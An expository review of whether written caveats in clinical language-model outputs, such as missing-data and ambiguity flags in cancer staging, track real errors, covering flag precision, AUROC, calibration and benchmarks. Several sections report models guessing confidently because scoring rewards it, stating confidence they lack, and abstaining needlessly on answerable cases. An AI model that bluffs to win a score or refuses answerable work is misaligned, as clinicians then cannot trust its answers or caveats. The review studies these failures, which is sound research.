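# Self-written caveats in clinical language-model outputs: do warnings about missing or ambiguous data track real errors?

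## What a written caveat is and how it can be tested against errors

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and summarise documents. Researchers and hospitals have tried such models on clinical paperwork, for tasks such as staging a cancer from a scan report, summarising a record or suggesting a diagnosis. A model often adds a caveat, which is a remark about the limits of its answer, such as "nodal status not documented" or "staging ambiguous". If caveats appeared mostly on wrong answers, a busy clinician could check those and move quickly through the rest. Caveats that appeared equally often on right and wrong answers would make the clinician spend time rechecking sound answers without making the faulty ones easier to find.

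Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports* describes two systems that staged lung cancers from English radiology reports. They were built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2, which have since been superseded. The better system classified the tumour, lymph nodes and distant spread all correctly in 65% of cases.

The example that follows is invented. A radiologist dictates this report on a patient with biopsy-proven lung cancer:

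> Solid mass in the right upper lobe, 2.6 cm, surrounded by lung. Enlarged right lower paratracheal lymph node, consistent with metastasis. Subcarinal lymph node of borderline size, indeterminate. No pleural effusion. No other lung nodules. Liver normal.

A clinician asks a model for the cancer stage, and it writes: "T1c N2a M0, stage IIB. Adrenal glands not described. Staging ambiguous: if the subcarinal node is involved, N2b and stage IIIA." The remark about the adrenal glands is a missing-data flag, a caveat that a named item is missing from the record. The remark about the subcarinal node is an ambiguity flag, a caveat that the record supports more than one reading.

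The letters come from TNM staging, which grades the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M), then combines the three grades into a stage. Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer*, set out the current rules, in force since January 2025. A tumour over 2 cm and up to 3 cm is T1c. N2 means cancer in the lymph nodes of the central chest on the tumour's side, or in the subcarinal nodes just below the fork of the windpipe. The ninth edition splits N2 into N2a, for a single group of nodes, and N2b, for several. With no distant spread (M0), a T1 tumour is stage IIB with N2a and stage IIIA with N2b, so the borderline node decides the stage.

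*Clinical TNM Lung Cancer Staging* (Kuhtić, Mandić Paulić and colleagues, 2025) lists the adrenal glands, liver and bones as common sites of hidden metastases. An adrenal metastasis would put the patient in stage IV, where drugs that act on the whole body usually replace surgery or radiation meant to cure.

### Caveats and the signals that resemble them

Real outputs are more varied than the invented example. Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026), in *CRISS*, built an assistant for cancer registrars, the staff who code each case for cancer statistics, and sorted its cautious replies into six kinds. Two match the flags above: the model asks for more information, or it acknowledges ambiguity. In two others, the model gives no code because it "cannot determine" one or refuses outright. Both are abstention, which means declining to answer or choosing "unable to determine". The fifth kind is a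 conditional answer ("If the biopsy confirms malignancy, the site would be coded as C25.0"), which works much like the ambiguity flag in the example because it tells the reader what the answer depends on. In the sixth, the model refers the registrar to a physician or a senior colleague.

Seth and colleagues then counted these remarks in roughly 4,600 answers from 22 model set-ups. Commercial models that drew on the coding manuals showed some form of caution in 23.1% of answers, compared with 15.3% for openly downloadable models with the same manuals. Nearly all of the difference was in ambiguity flags (17.8% against 10.3%). The commercial models asked for more information slightly less often (1.6% against 2.7%), so a single "caution rate" can obscure differences in opposite directions. The prompt also matters, because the designers told the model to state when the retrieved passages did not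 settle a question and to name what was missing. The counts should be treated with some care because six of the seven models listed individually share a rate of exactly 16.2%. Seth and colleagues did not check whether the cautious answers were wrong more often than the others.

Unlike a flag, a hedge weakens a claim, with wording such as "possibly" or "cannot exclude", without naming a missing item or a rival reading. It may only reflect writing style. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) counted hedges in chest X-ray reports and found that radiologists wrote "suggestive of" 0.49 times per thousand words. A model trained to imitate such reports wrote it 2.17 times per thousand words, and 4.74 times after a further round of reinforcement learning. More doubtful findings are unlikely to explain this nearly tenfold difference. A hedge can also be copied. Radiologists hedged about once in every two reports in the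 same collection, and a model that repeats "possible pneumonia" from its source expresses the radiologist's doubt and perhaps none of its own.

A confidence score is a number a model outputs, when asked, for how likely its answer is to be right. It differs from the probability the model computes internally for the words it picks. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, collected both on medical exam questions. In one condition, the confidence scores from Llama 3, a small open model, averaged 0.97, while its internal probabilities averaged 0.28. Most published tests study confidence scores, which are easy to collect and grade. Their results apply to written caveats only by analogy.

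Generic disclaimers ("this output does not replace professional judgement") belong in none of these groups, because a sentence that appears under every output gives no information about any particular output.

### Doubt in the record and mistakes in reading it

Some doubt comes from the record itself, and even a skilled reader could not remove it without more tests or a phone call. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification for [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT reports* found four sources of such doubt when physicians labelled lung-cancer scan reports: the reporting doctor was unsure, the wording was unclear, a crucial detail was left out, or the scanner could not resolve the finding. The invented report has at least two of these, since the radiologist was unsure about the subcarinal node and left out the adrenal glands. Omission was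 among the rarer sources in the real reports, which suggests that a model that checks only for missing items would overlook most of the doubt in them.

Caveats about the record can miss the model's own mistakes. If the model had used the eighth edition of the staging rules, under which T1 with any N2 disease was stage IIIA, it would have written "stage IIIA" for a patient who is stage IIB. The record is clear on that point, and a flag about adrenal glands or borderline nodes would not reveal the error. To flag it, the model would have to detect that its staging rules might be wrong, which is a different skill from detecting gaps in the record.

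A caveat about the record and an error in the output are not necessarily connected. They may still occur together in practice, because any reader, human or model, has more chances to make mistakes on a difficult record, but whether they do has to be measured.

### Is the caveat true, and is the output wrong?

A caveat can be tested in two ways, which studies often conflate. In the record test, a reviewer checks whether the caveat is true of the record, for example whether the report really fails to mention the adrenal glands. This can be done for a single output. The error test requires a set of outputs, because it compares how often those with the caveat are wrong with how often those without it are.

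In the invented case, both flags pass the record test, but the stage is still right. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), which publishes the TNM classification, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) to choose the less advanced category when in doubt. A suspicious but not definite liver lesion, for example, counts as M0. By the same rule, the indeterminate subcarinal node does not count, and the category remains N2a. The missing adrenal findings don't change the stage either, because the American College of Surgeons, in its training slides *N Category* (2021), instructs clinicians to record M0 unless there is evidence of metastases. If a model that knows these conventions staged several hundred reports like this one, its caveats would all pass the record test but fail the error test, because the flagged stages would be wrong no more often than the rest.

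Conversely, a false flag can accompany a wrong output. The invented report could end with one more sentence: "Left suprarenal mass, 2.2 cm, metastatic." Suprarenal means adrenal. If the model misses that sentence, it writes exactly what it wrote before, including "Adrenal glands not described". The flag is now false, and the model's stage of IIB is wrong because the patient has stage IV disease. If most false flags arise from sentences the model missed, they will be a very good indicator of wrong outputs. A reviewer grading caveats for accuracy would count this one as a fault, but it would help someone looking for errors.

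The record test also depends on which documents count as the record. The UICC warns against using the category X ("cannot be assessed") when the information is merely unavailable to one member of the team. A model that sees only a scan report is in the same position as that team member. Its caveat "Nodal status not documented" may be true of the report even though the patient's file already contains a biopsy result.

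Even with the whole file open, experts disagree about whether a report is uncertain. In the study by Barlow and colleagues, two nuclear medicine physicians labelled 461 reports separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), was 0.77 for tumour, 0.94 for nodes and 0.82 for metastases, but 0.38 for whether the report was uncertain at all. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) cites similar disagreement among experts about the probability that a given hedging phrase implies. A model whose ambiguity flags agree only moderately with one physician may therefore be doing about as well as a second physician would.

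A weakness of the error test is that standards differ on what counts as wrong. According to the American College of Surgeons, a physician who is unsure between two N categories should assign the lower one, while a registrar should leave the field blank, so the same output can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Researchers therefore fix a reference standard, usually the judgement of clinicians. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used two senior radiologists. Some cases are determinable, which means the conclusion is the same whatever the missing items turn out to be. For example, if metastases are already proven in the liver and bone, the stage is the same whether or not the adrenal glands are involved.

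Some studies of hedges measure a third property, faithfulness, which is how well a model's hedges match its internal confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated that confidence by drawing further answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the original. Faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong disease stage ten times out of ten, without a hedge, is still perfectly faithful.

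### Counting flags against errors

The error test begins with a four-cell table that sorts outputs by whether they have a caveat and whether they are wrong. In a hypothetical set of 200 staging outputs, 30 are wrong. The model put a caveat on 50 of the 200, and 15 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

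Flag precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 15/50, or 30%. Flag sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that were flagged, here 15/30, or 50%. The two must be read together, because a generic disclaimer on all 200 outputs would have a sensitivity of 100% but a precision of 15%, the overall error rate. Flags are informative only if their precision exceeds that rate. Here it is twice the rate, and only 10% of unflagged outputs are wrong (15/150), so a flagged output is three times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. A clinician who rechecked every flagged output would find one error for every three or four records but would still miss half the errors.

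*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) computes the accuracy of all answers that contain a given hedge, which is one minus the hedge's precision as an error flag. If answers with "possibly" are right 70% of the time, then "possibly" has a flag precision of 30%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) combines both kinds of mistake into one number. It is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong output as riskier than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A flag has only two levels, so many pairs tie. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, gives the usual convention of counting a tie as one half. The invented set has 30 × 170 = 5,100 pairs of a wrong and a right output. In 15 × 135 = 2,025 of them, only the wrong output has a flag. In another 2,550, both outputs have a flag or neither does, and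 these ties count as 1,275. The AUROC is therefore (2,025 + 1,275)/5,100, or about 0.65, which is better than chance but well below the maximum of 1.

AUROC can stay the same as errors become rarer, even though a smaller share of flagged outputs are wrong. Suppose a better model makes only 6 errors in 200 outputs, and its caveats still catch half the errors and fall on about a fifth of the right answers. The AUROC stays at 0.65, but only 3 of the roughly 43 flagged outputs are wrong, a precision of 7%. Clinicians might well stop reading such flags. For imbalanced data like this, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) prefers a measure built on precision, the area under the precision-recall curve.

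A system can also use caveats to choose which answers to release and which to hold back for a person. This is called selective classification, which *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. Coverage is the share of answers released, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If a hospital holds back every flagged output in the invented set, coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and selective risk is 10%, down from 15% with nothing held back. Holding back 50 outputs at random would have left the risk at about 15%. A perfect signal would have removed all 30 errors and brought the risk to zero, so the caveats achieve a third of the possible reduction.

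A yes-or-no flag offers only that one setting, whereas a confidence score lets the hospital move the threshold and plot selective risk against coverage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on screening for eye disease, reports two points on such a curve: the error rate when the system keeps 90% of its predictions, and the largest coverage at which the error rate stays within 5%. The invented caveats cannot meet the 5% limit, because 10% of the outputs without a flag are wrong.

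### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives at 80%, four in five are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence inside each:

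$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*. The terms acc and conf are the accuracy and mean stated confidence in that bin. A perfect ECE is zero. Suppose each unflagged output in the invented set also had a stated confidence of 95%, and each flagged output 80%. The unflagged outputs are right 90% of the time and the flagged ones 70%, so the ECE is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.06.

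ECE varies widely among real models. On 500 medical exam questions with no added warnings, Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.04 for GPT-5. The much smaller Mistral 7B was right half the time, but its stated confidence averaged 0.99, which gave it an ECE of 0.49. They also measured the share of all answers that were both wrong and confident. The nearest equivalent for caveats is the share of outputs that are wrong and unflagged, which is 15 in 200, or 7.5%, in the invented set.

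A score can have a low ECE and still fail to distinguish errors from correct outputs. Suppose the model states 85% confidence for each of the 200 outputs. Since 170 are right, accuracy is 85% and the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 because every output has the same score. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) avoids ECE for a related reason. A hospital that wants to keep errors below some limit needs to know the risk at the threshold it will use, which an average over all confidence levels does not provide. A written caveat such as "staging ambiguous" has no number attached, so nobody can compute its calibration without first deciding what probability the words stand for.

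### Two partial tables from practice

Few published studies fill in all four cells for any signal. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) comes fairly close, though it tests a computed signal rather than a written caveat. An automatic checker accepted a large number of claims about heart disease, and a second model also judged them. Experts then reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without knowing the verdicts. Claims that the second model disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random, which is the pattern expected if a signal tracks errors. But the whole sample contained only five errors, so the 27.3% must be three claims out of eleven. The second model rejected three of the five errors, but its sensitivity can't be taken as 60%, because disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample.

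*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used confidence scores to choose which items, extracted by a model from clinical-trial protocols, people should recheck. Reviewers upheld 35 of the 40 items with the lowest scores, so low confidence, treated as an error flag, had a precision of about 12%, or one error for every eight items rechecked. They also upheld all 24 items drawn at random from the remainder, but a run of 24 correct items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. These results therefore leave open whether low-scoring items were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

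## Why a caveat may or may not follow the model's errors

### Reasons to expect a link

The simplest reason to expect caveats on wrong outputs is that the same missing information can cause both. If a report omits a fact that the stage depends on, the model has to guess, and a careful reader would also remark on the omission. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing information adds to errors. They asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without naming the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the shortened questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

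The effect is probably smaller on average in clinical records. Sadi and colleagues always removed something essential, but many gaps in a record don't change the conclusion. In the invented lung-cancer report, for example, leaving out a description of the adrenal glands did not change the conclusion.

Models also have some internal information about whether they are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, and the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. The training used trivia questions without supporting documents, yet the predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant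 document to the prompt. A missing-data flag needs a similar internal estimate that is lower when the information is absent.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how such an estimate reaches the output in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They asked Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, to rate its confidence in short answers. They then copied the model's internal activity from just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. So the model had formed an evaluation while answering, and the rating drew on it. The rating was only moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71.

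If difficult records cause both caveats and errors, one model's caveats should predict another model's errors nearly as well as its own. If caveats instead draw on a model's internal evaluation, they should predict its own errors better. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Under either explanation, deleting a fact that the answer needs should increase both errors and caveats on the same records.

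### From internal signal to written words

A language model writes a caveat the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far. The phrase "staging ambiguous" is likely to follow a staging report because many human-written reports contain such remarks. The model can therefore produce the phrase without using any internal signal it has about whether its answer is correct.

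Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested how closely hedges follow that signal. They estimated a model's internal confidence from 20 repeated answers, much as Liu and Cohan later did, and compared it with how decisive the original answer sounded. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models of the time almost never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions to hedge if uncertain, the best score was 0.70, and nearly all the others stayed below 0.6. The models hedged on some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge on others that they contradicted on the next try.

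Liu and Cohan tested whether a hedge such as "perhaps" has a stable meaning for a given model, even if a human reader would misjudge it. Across 13 models, they found that the average internal confidence behind a given hedge shifted from one set of questions to another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, rankings of hedges by confidence had an average correlation of 0.86 across question sets when "no hedge" was counted as one of the phrases, but only 0.39 when it was excluded. For that model, at least, the presence of a hedge seems to carry more information than its wording. If so, a hospital would do better to treat caveats as yes-or-no flags than to infer degrees of doubt from their wording.

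The choice of words is itself a source of error. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models the output of a simulated prediction system and asked them to describe its uncertainty with one of seven phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The models did not have to assess their own uncertainty, but they still chose phrases that matched the numbers poorly, even when the prompt gave the exact summary statistics.

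A model's apparent confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Under a second prompt, which let the models pass and took off two points for a wrong answer, they passed on 26.8% of those high-confidence questions. The correlation between the score and the decision to answer was close to zero. Larger models may be more consistent, but the result suggests caution in using a confidence score as a substitute for a written caveat or an abstention.

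Training can narrow the gap between a model's internal signal and its wording. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes this gap as a readout failure, in which the signal exists but the generated text does not convey it faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for confidence scores that matched the consistency of their answers, giving extra weight to cases where the model also judged that match accurately. A second step turned the scores into hedges. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the single dataset used for training.

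Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that a model trained on hedges may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. A clinical equivalent would be to write "nodal status not documented" under every short report. Such a caveat would tend to stay after someone added the nodal findings, whereas a caveat that depended on the missing fact would disappear. Comparing the model's outputs for the same record with and without the fact can therefore distinguish the two kinds of caveat.

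### What scoring rewards

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the right stage. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "unable to determine". Guessing then earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model that developers select for high scores will guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is a main reason why confident errors survive the later stages of training. The calculation changes if a wrong answer costs *L* points. With a probability *p* of being right, guessing beats abstaining only when

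$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Such penalties are rare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. This scoring can rank a model higher even when it makes more errors. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

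Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models of 2025 how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as that credit rose, so their behaviour responds to stated scoring rules. But all four still guessed so often that, under the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty for wrong answers, they scored worse than a model that never answered.

This argument applies most directly to abstention. If a grader checks only whether the stage matches the answer key, "stage IIB" earns the same point with or without "staging ambiguous" after it. Accuracy scoring thus discourages a model from withholding a stage, but it neither rewards nor penalizes a caveat added to the stage, whether or not the caveat is accurate.

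Training on human preferences may discourage caveats more directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn to score confident answers higher. A developer who rewarded visible caution instead could end up with a model that adds caveats to sound outputs as well as faulty ones.

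If incentives of this kind shape caveats, their frequency should vary with the developer, the training method and the prompt, even between models with similar error rates. Models would also abstain less often than their errors warrant, but would abstain more when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Errors with no gap behind them

Suppose a radiology report gives the tumour's current size and, for comparison, its size on an earlier scan. The model uses the earlier size and assigns the wrong T category. No truthful remark about the record would reveal the mistake, as with the outdated staging rules in the earlier example. The model's output may also show no uncertainty about the reading if the model makes the same mistake every time.

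Yona and colleagues (2026) call such confident errors "honest mistakes". They also reviewed how well confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones. Most published AUROCs for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28%.

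Those figures limit how well a caveat can track errors if it only reports such a signal, however well it is worded. Yona and colleagues conjecture that this limit is fundamental, at least for questions about obscure facts. They acknowledge the opposing view that models may contain better information about the truth than current methods can extract. Errors might also be easier to detect in clinical extraction than in trivia, because the model can compare its answer with the source text.

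Reviewers could check this argument by sorting errors by cause. Flag sensitivity should be higher for errors caused by a missing or unclear finding than for errors where the model misread a clear one. A single figure for all errors would then depend on the mix of the two, and a study that created its errors by deleting information would overstate the share of errors that caveats catch in ordinary use. Such a study could instead understate that share if the model overlooks the deletions, because absent text can be hard to notice.

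### Items the search step did not find

A patient's full record is often too long or too expensive to give to a model, so many clinical tools search it first and pass on only the passages that seem relevant. If the search misses a biopsy report that records nodal status, the model may write "nodal status not documented" even though the information is in the patient's file.

That false flag may still signal a wrong stage. Passages that look complete are more dangerous. Suppose the search returns last year's scan, with normal adrenal glands, and misses last month's, which shows a metastasis. The model has an answer for every item it needs, so nothing prompts a caveat, and the stage is wrong.

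Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that omissions like this will become the main weakness of clinical AI tools. A clinician can check an invented statement by following a link to its source, but an omitted fact has no link. They argue this without measuring it, and they know of no large study of how much harm such omissions do. In their ongoing interviews, all eight clinicians so far raised hallucination as a concern, but none had given serious thought to omissions until the interviewer brought them up.

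Searching also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a test with no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer. A model might then write N0, meaning no cancer in the lymph nodes, where "not documented" would have been more accurate.

Researchers could measure the effect of the search step by running the same model on the same patients twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with the whole file. False missing-data flags should be less common with the whole file, provided the model can handle the length. A reviewer who sees only the passages would mark those flags as correct in both runs, so the record test has to use the whole file.

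### Rare errors and flag precision

As the earlier four-cell example showed, flag precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the link between caveats and errors stays the same. To see how far it falls, let *e* be the error rate, *s* the flag sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that have a flag. Then

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{s\,e}{s\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

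Sadi and colleagues measured hedging on general factual questions rather than caveats on clinical text. Their models hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 outputs from models with progressively lower error rates.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong and flagged | Right and flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 37 | 94 | 28% |
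| 10% | 100 | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| 5% | 50 | 12 | 105 | 10% |
| 3% | 30 | 7 | 108 | 6% |

The number of flags falls only slightly, from 131 to 115, while the number of errors among them falls from 37 to 7. A clinician using the best of these models would recheck about 16 flagged outputs to find one mistake. In the original experiment, where about 44% of the answers were wrong, the same hedges had a precision of 64%.

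Catching more errors does not improve a flag's precision if false alarms rise in proportion. The invented staging flags caught twice the share of errors, yet their precision at a 3% error rate was almost the same. At a given error rate, precision depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*, which is a little over 2 in both cases. For half of all flags to be right at a 3% error rate, the ratio would have to be about 32. A flag that caught half the errors could then appear on no more than about 1.5% of the correct outputs.

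The calculation assumes that *s* and *f* stay fixed as models improve, but they may change. If better models mainly eliminate the errors they were unsure about, the remaining errors will be ones they make confidently, and sensitivity will fall as well. If they also stop hedging on correct answers, precision might not fall. Studies of caveats therefore need to report both rates along with the error rate, because precision measured on an error-prone model is a poor guide to precision on a more accurate one.

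## Experiments that withhold information the answer needs

Several research groups have withheld information from exam questions, short invented cases and synthetic letters to see how models respond. Most gave the model an explicit way to decline, such as an "unable to determine" option, and counted how often the model used it. Their results therefore concern abstention more than free-text caveats.

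### Gaps that matter and gaps that do not

A fair test has to separate records in which the missing item could change the answer from records in which it could not. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, did this with clinical scoring systems, which award points for findings and compare the total with a threshold. Let *S*ₘᵢₙ be the total if every missing item scores as low as possible, *S*ₘₐₓ the total if every missing item scores as high as possible, and *T* the threshold. A case is determinable when

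$$S_{\min} \ge T \quad\text{or}\quad S_{\max} < T$$

and undeterminable when the threshold falls inside the range:

$$S_{\min} < T \le S_{\max}$$

The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or "mini-stroke". A total of 2 or more means high risk. One case in the benchmark describes a 65-year-old man with a past stroke and leaves out whether he has heart failure, diabetes or a history of high blood pressure. The stroke gives him 2 points and the three missing items could add up to 3 more, so his total is between 2 and 5. (The paper gives 3 to 5, apparently by mistake.) He is at high risk whatever the missing items are, so the case is determinable.

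Another version of the case leaves out the stroke as well. The total could now be anything from 0 to 5, so the right answer is "unable to determine". "Diabetes not documented" would correctly flag missing data in both versions, but the missing diabetes status could change the answer only in the second.

The benchmark has 94 such cases from 16 scoring systems, for conditions such as pneumonia, appendicitis and pancreatitis. Of these, 32 are complete, 30 are incomplete but determinable, and 32 are undeterminable. Watanabe and colleagues first asked eight models to explain each scoring system, and a physician graded the explanations. The team then tested each model only on the systems it had explained correctly, so its errors are unlikely to come from not knowing the rules.

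For each case, the models chose "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine" under three prompts. The base prompt asked only for a judgement, and the second asked the model to think step by step. The "safe" prompt added a plea to avoid mistakes, a claim that the user would go to prison over wrong answers, and an instruction to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure.

With complete information, every model answered correctly at least 93% of the time under every prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers on the incomplete cases.

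| Model | Determinable: base | Step by step | Safe | Undeterminable: base | Step by step | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
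| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Premature judgement was the more common fault. GPT-5.2 recognised only 3 of 28 undeterminable cases with the base prompt and 16 with step-by-step reasoning. Each figure is based on 21 to 32 cases, with one answer per case, so small differences between models mean little.

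Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy on determinable cases tended to be lower where accuracy on undeterminable cases was higher (rank correlation −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgements inevitably increases needless abstention, but their table only partly supports this. Switching from the base prompt to the safe prompt improved every model's accuracy on undeterminable cases, and six of the eight models lost no accuracy on determinable ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.43 to 0.67 on undeterminable cases and stayed at 1.00 on determinable ones. The correlation seems to arise largely because some models abstain more readily than others.

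The labels are strict. A case counts as undeterminable even if the missing findings are improbable, but a clinician may read a note that doesn't mention a stroke as meaning there was none. Cancer staging requires a similar inference, since clinicians record M0 unless there is evidence of metastases. Watanabe and colleagues did not test clinicians on the cases, reasoning that human performance on a task with fixed rules is theoretically 100%. Practising doctors might well score lower, and might accept some answers that the benchmark marks as wrong.

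### True flags beside wrong answers

A physician read the models' reasoning for each of the 125 errors in the 666 answers given under the step-by-step prompt. (The paper gives the total as 333, but its denominators add up to 666.) In 102 errors, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, often that an unmentioned finding was absent, and answered accordingly. In another 18, it treated the gap itself as decisive, either abstaining without checking whether the missing item could affect the answer or choosing the more severe category as a precaution. The remaining five fitted neither description.

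In one of the published examples, a 46-year-old man has acute pancreatitis, and the question is whether he meets the criteria for severe disease, which requires at least three of eight findings to be abnormal. Four findings are normal and four are not given, so his score could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the four missing blood tests by name and noted that abnormal results in three of them would make the disease severe. It then answered "Not met", on the grounds that the available findings were normal.

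GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with an Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition just after birth. It abstained, with a caveat that muscle tone was "not described". But the items that were described already added up to 7, which is in the normal range, and muscle tone could not have lowered the total.

Both caveats were true of the record and accompanied wrong answers, so a reader who followed them up would have caught the errors. In the pancreatitis case, the caveat was a better guide than the conclusion. But these are only two examples, and Watanabe and colleagues graded the final choice without counting caveats in the reasoning. The models may have listed missing items just as often in determinable cases that they got right. Counting the caveats in all 666 answers would directly test whether they track errors.

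### A second look at the same answer

The researchers did test a related signal. In a separate session, they showed each model the case and its own earlier answer and asked whether the answer was correct. A hospital could use a "no" as an error flag.

In the published counts for the step-by-step prompt, the eight models together gave 102 wrong answers and 124 right ones on the undeterminable cases. They rejected 9 of the wrong answers and 33 of the right ones. Flag precision, the share of rejected answers that were wrong, was 21% (9/42), compared with an error rate of 45% among all answers. Rechecking the same number of answers at random would have found about twice as many errors. All ten answers that Claude Opus 4.5 rejected were right.

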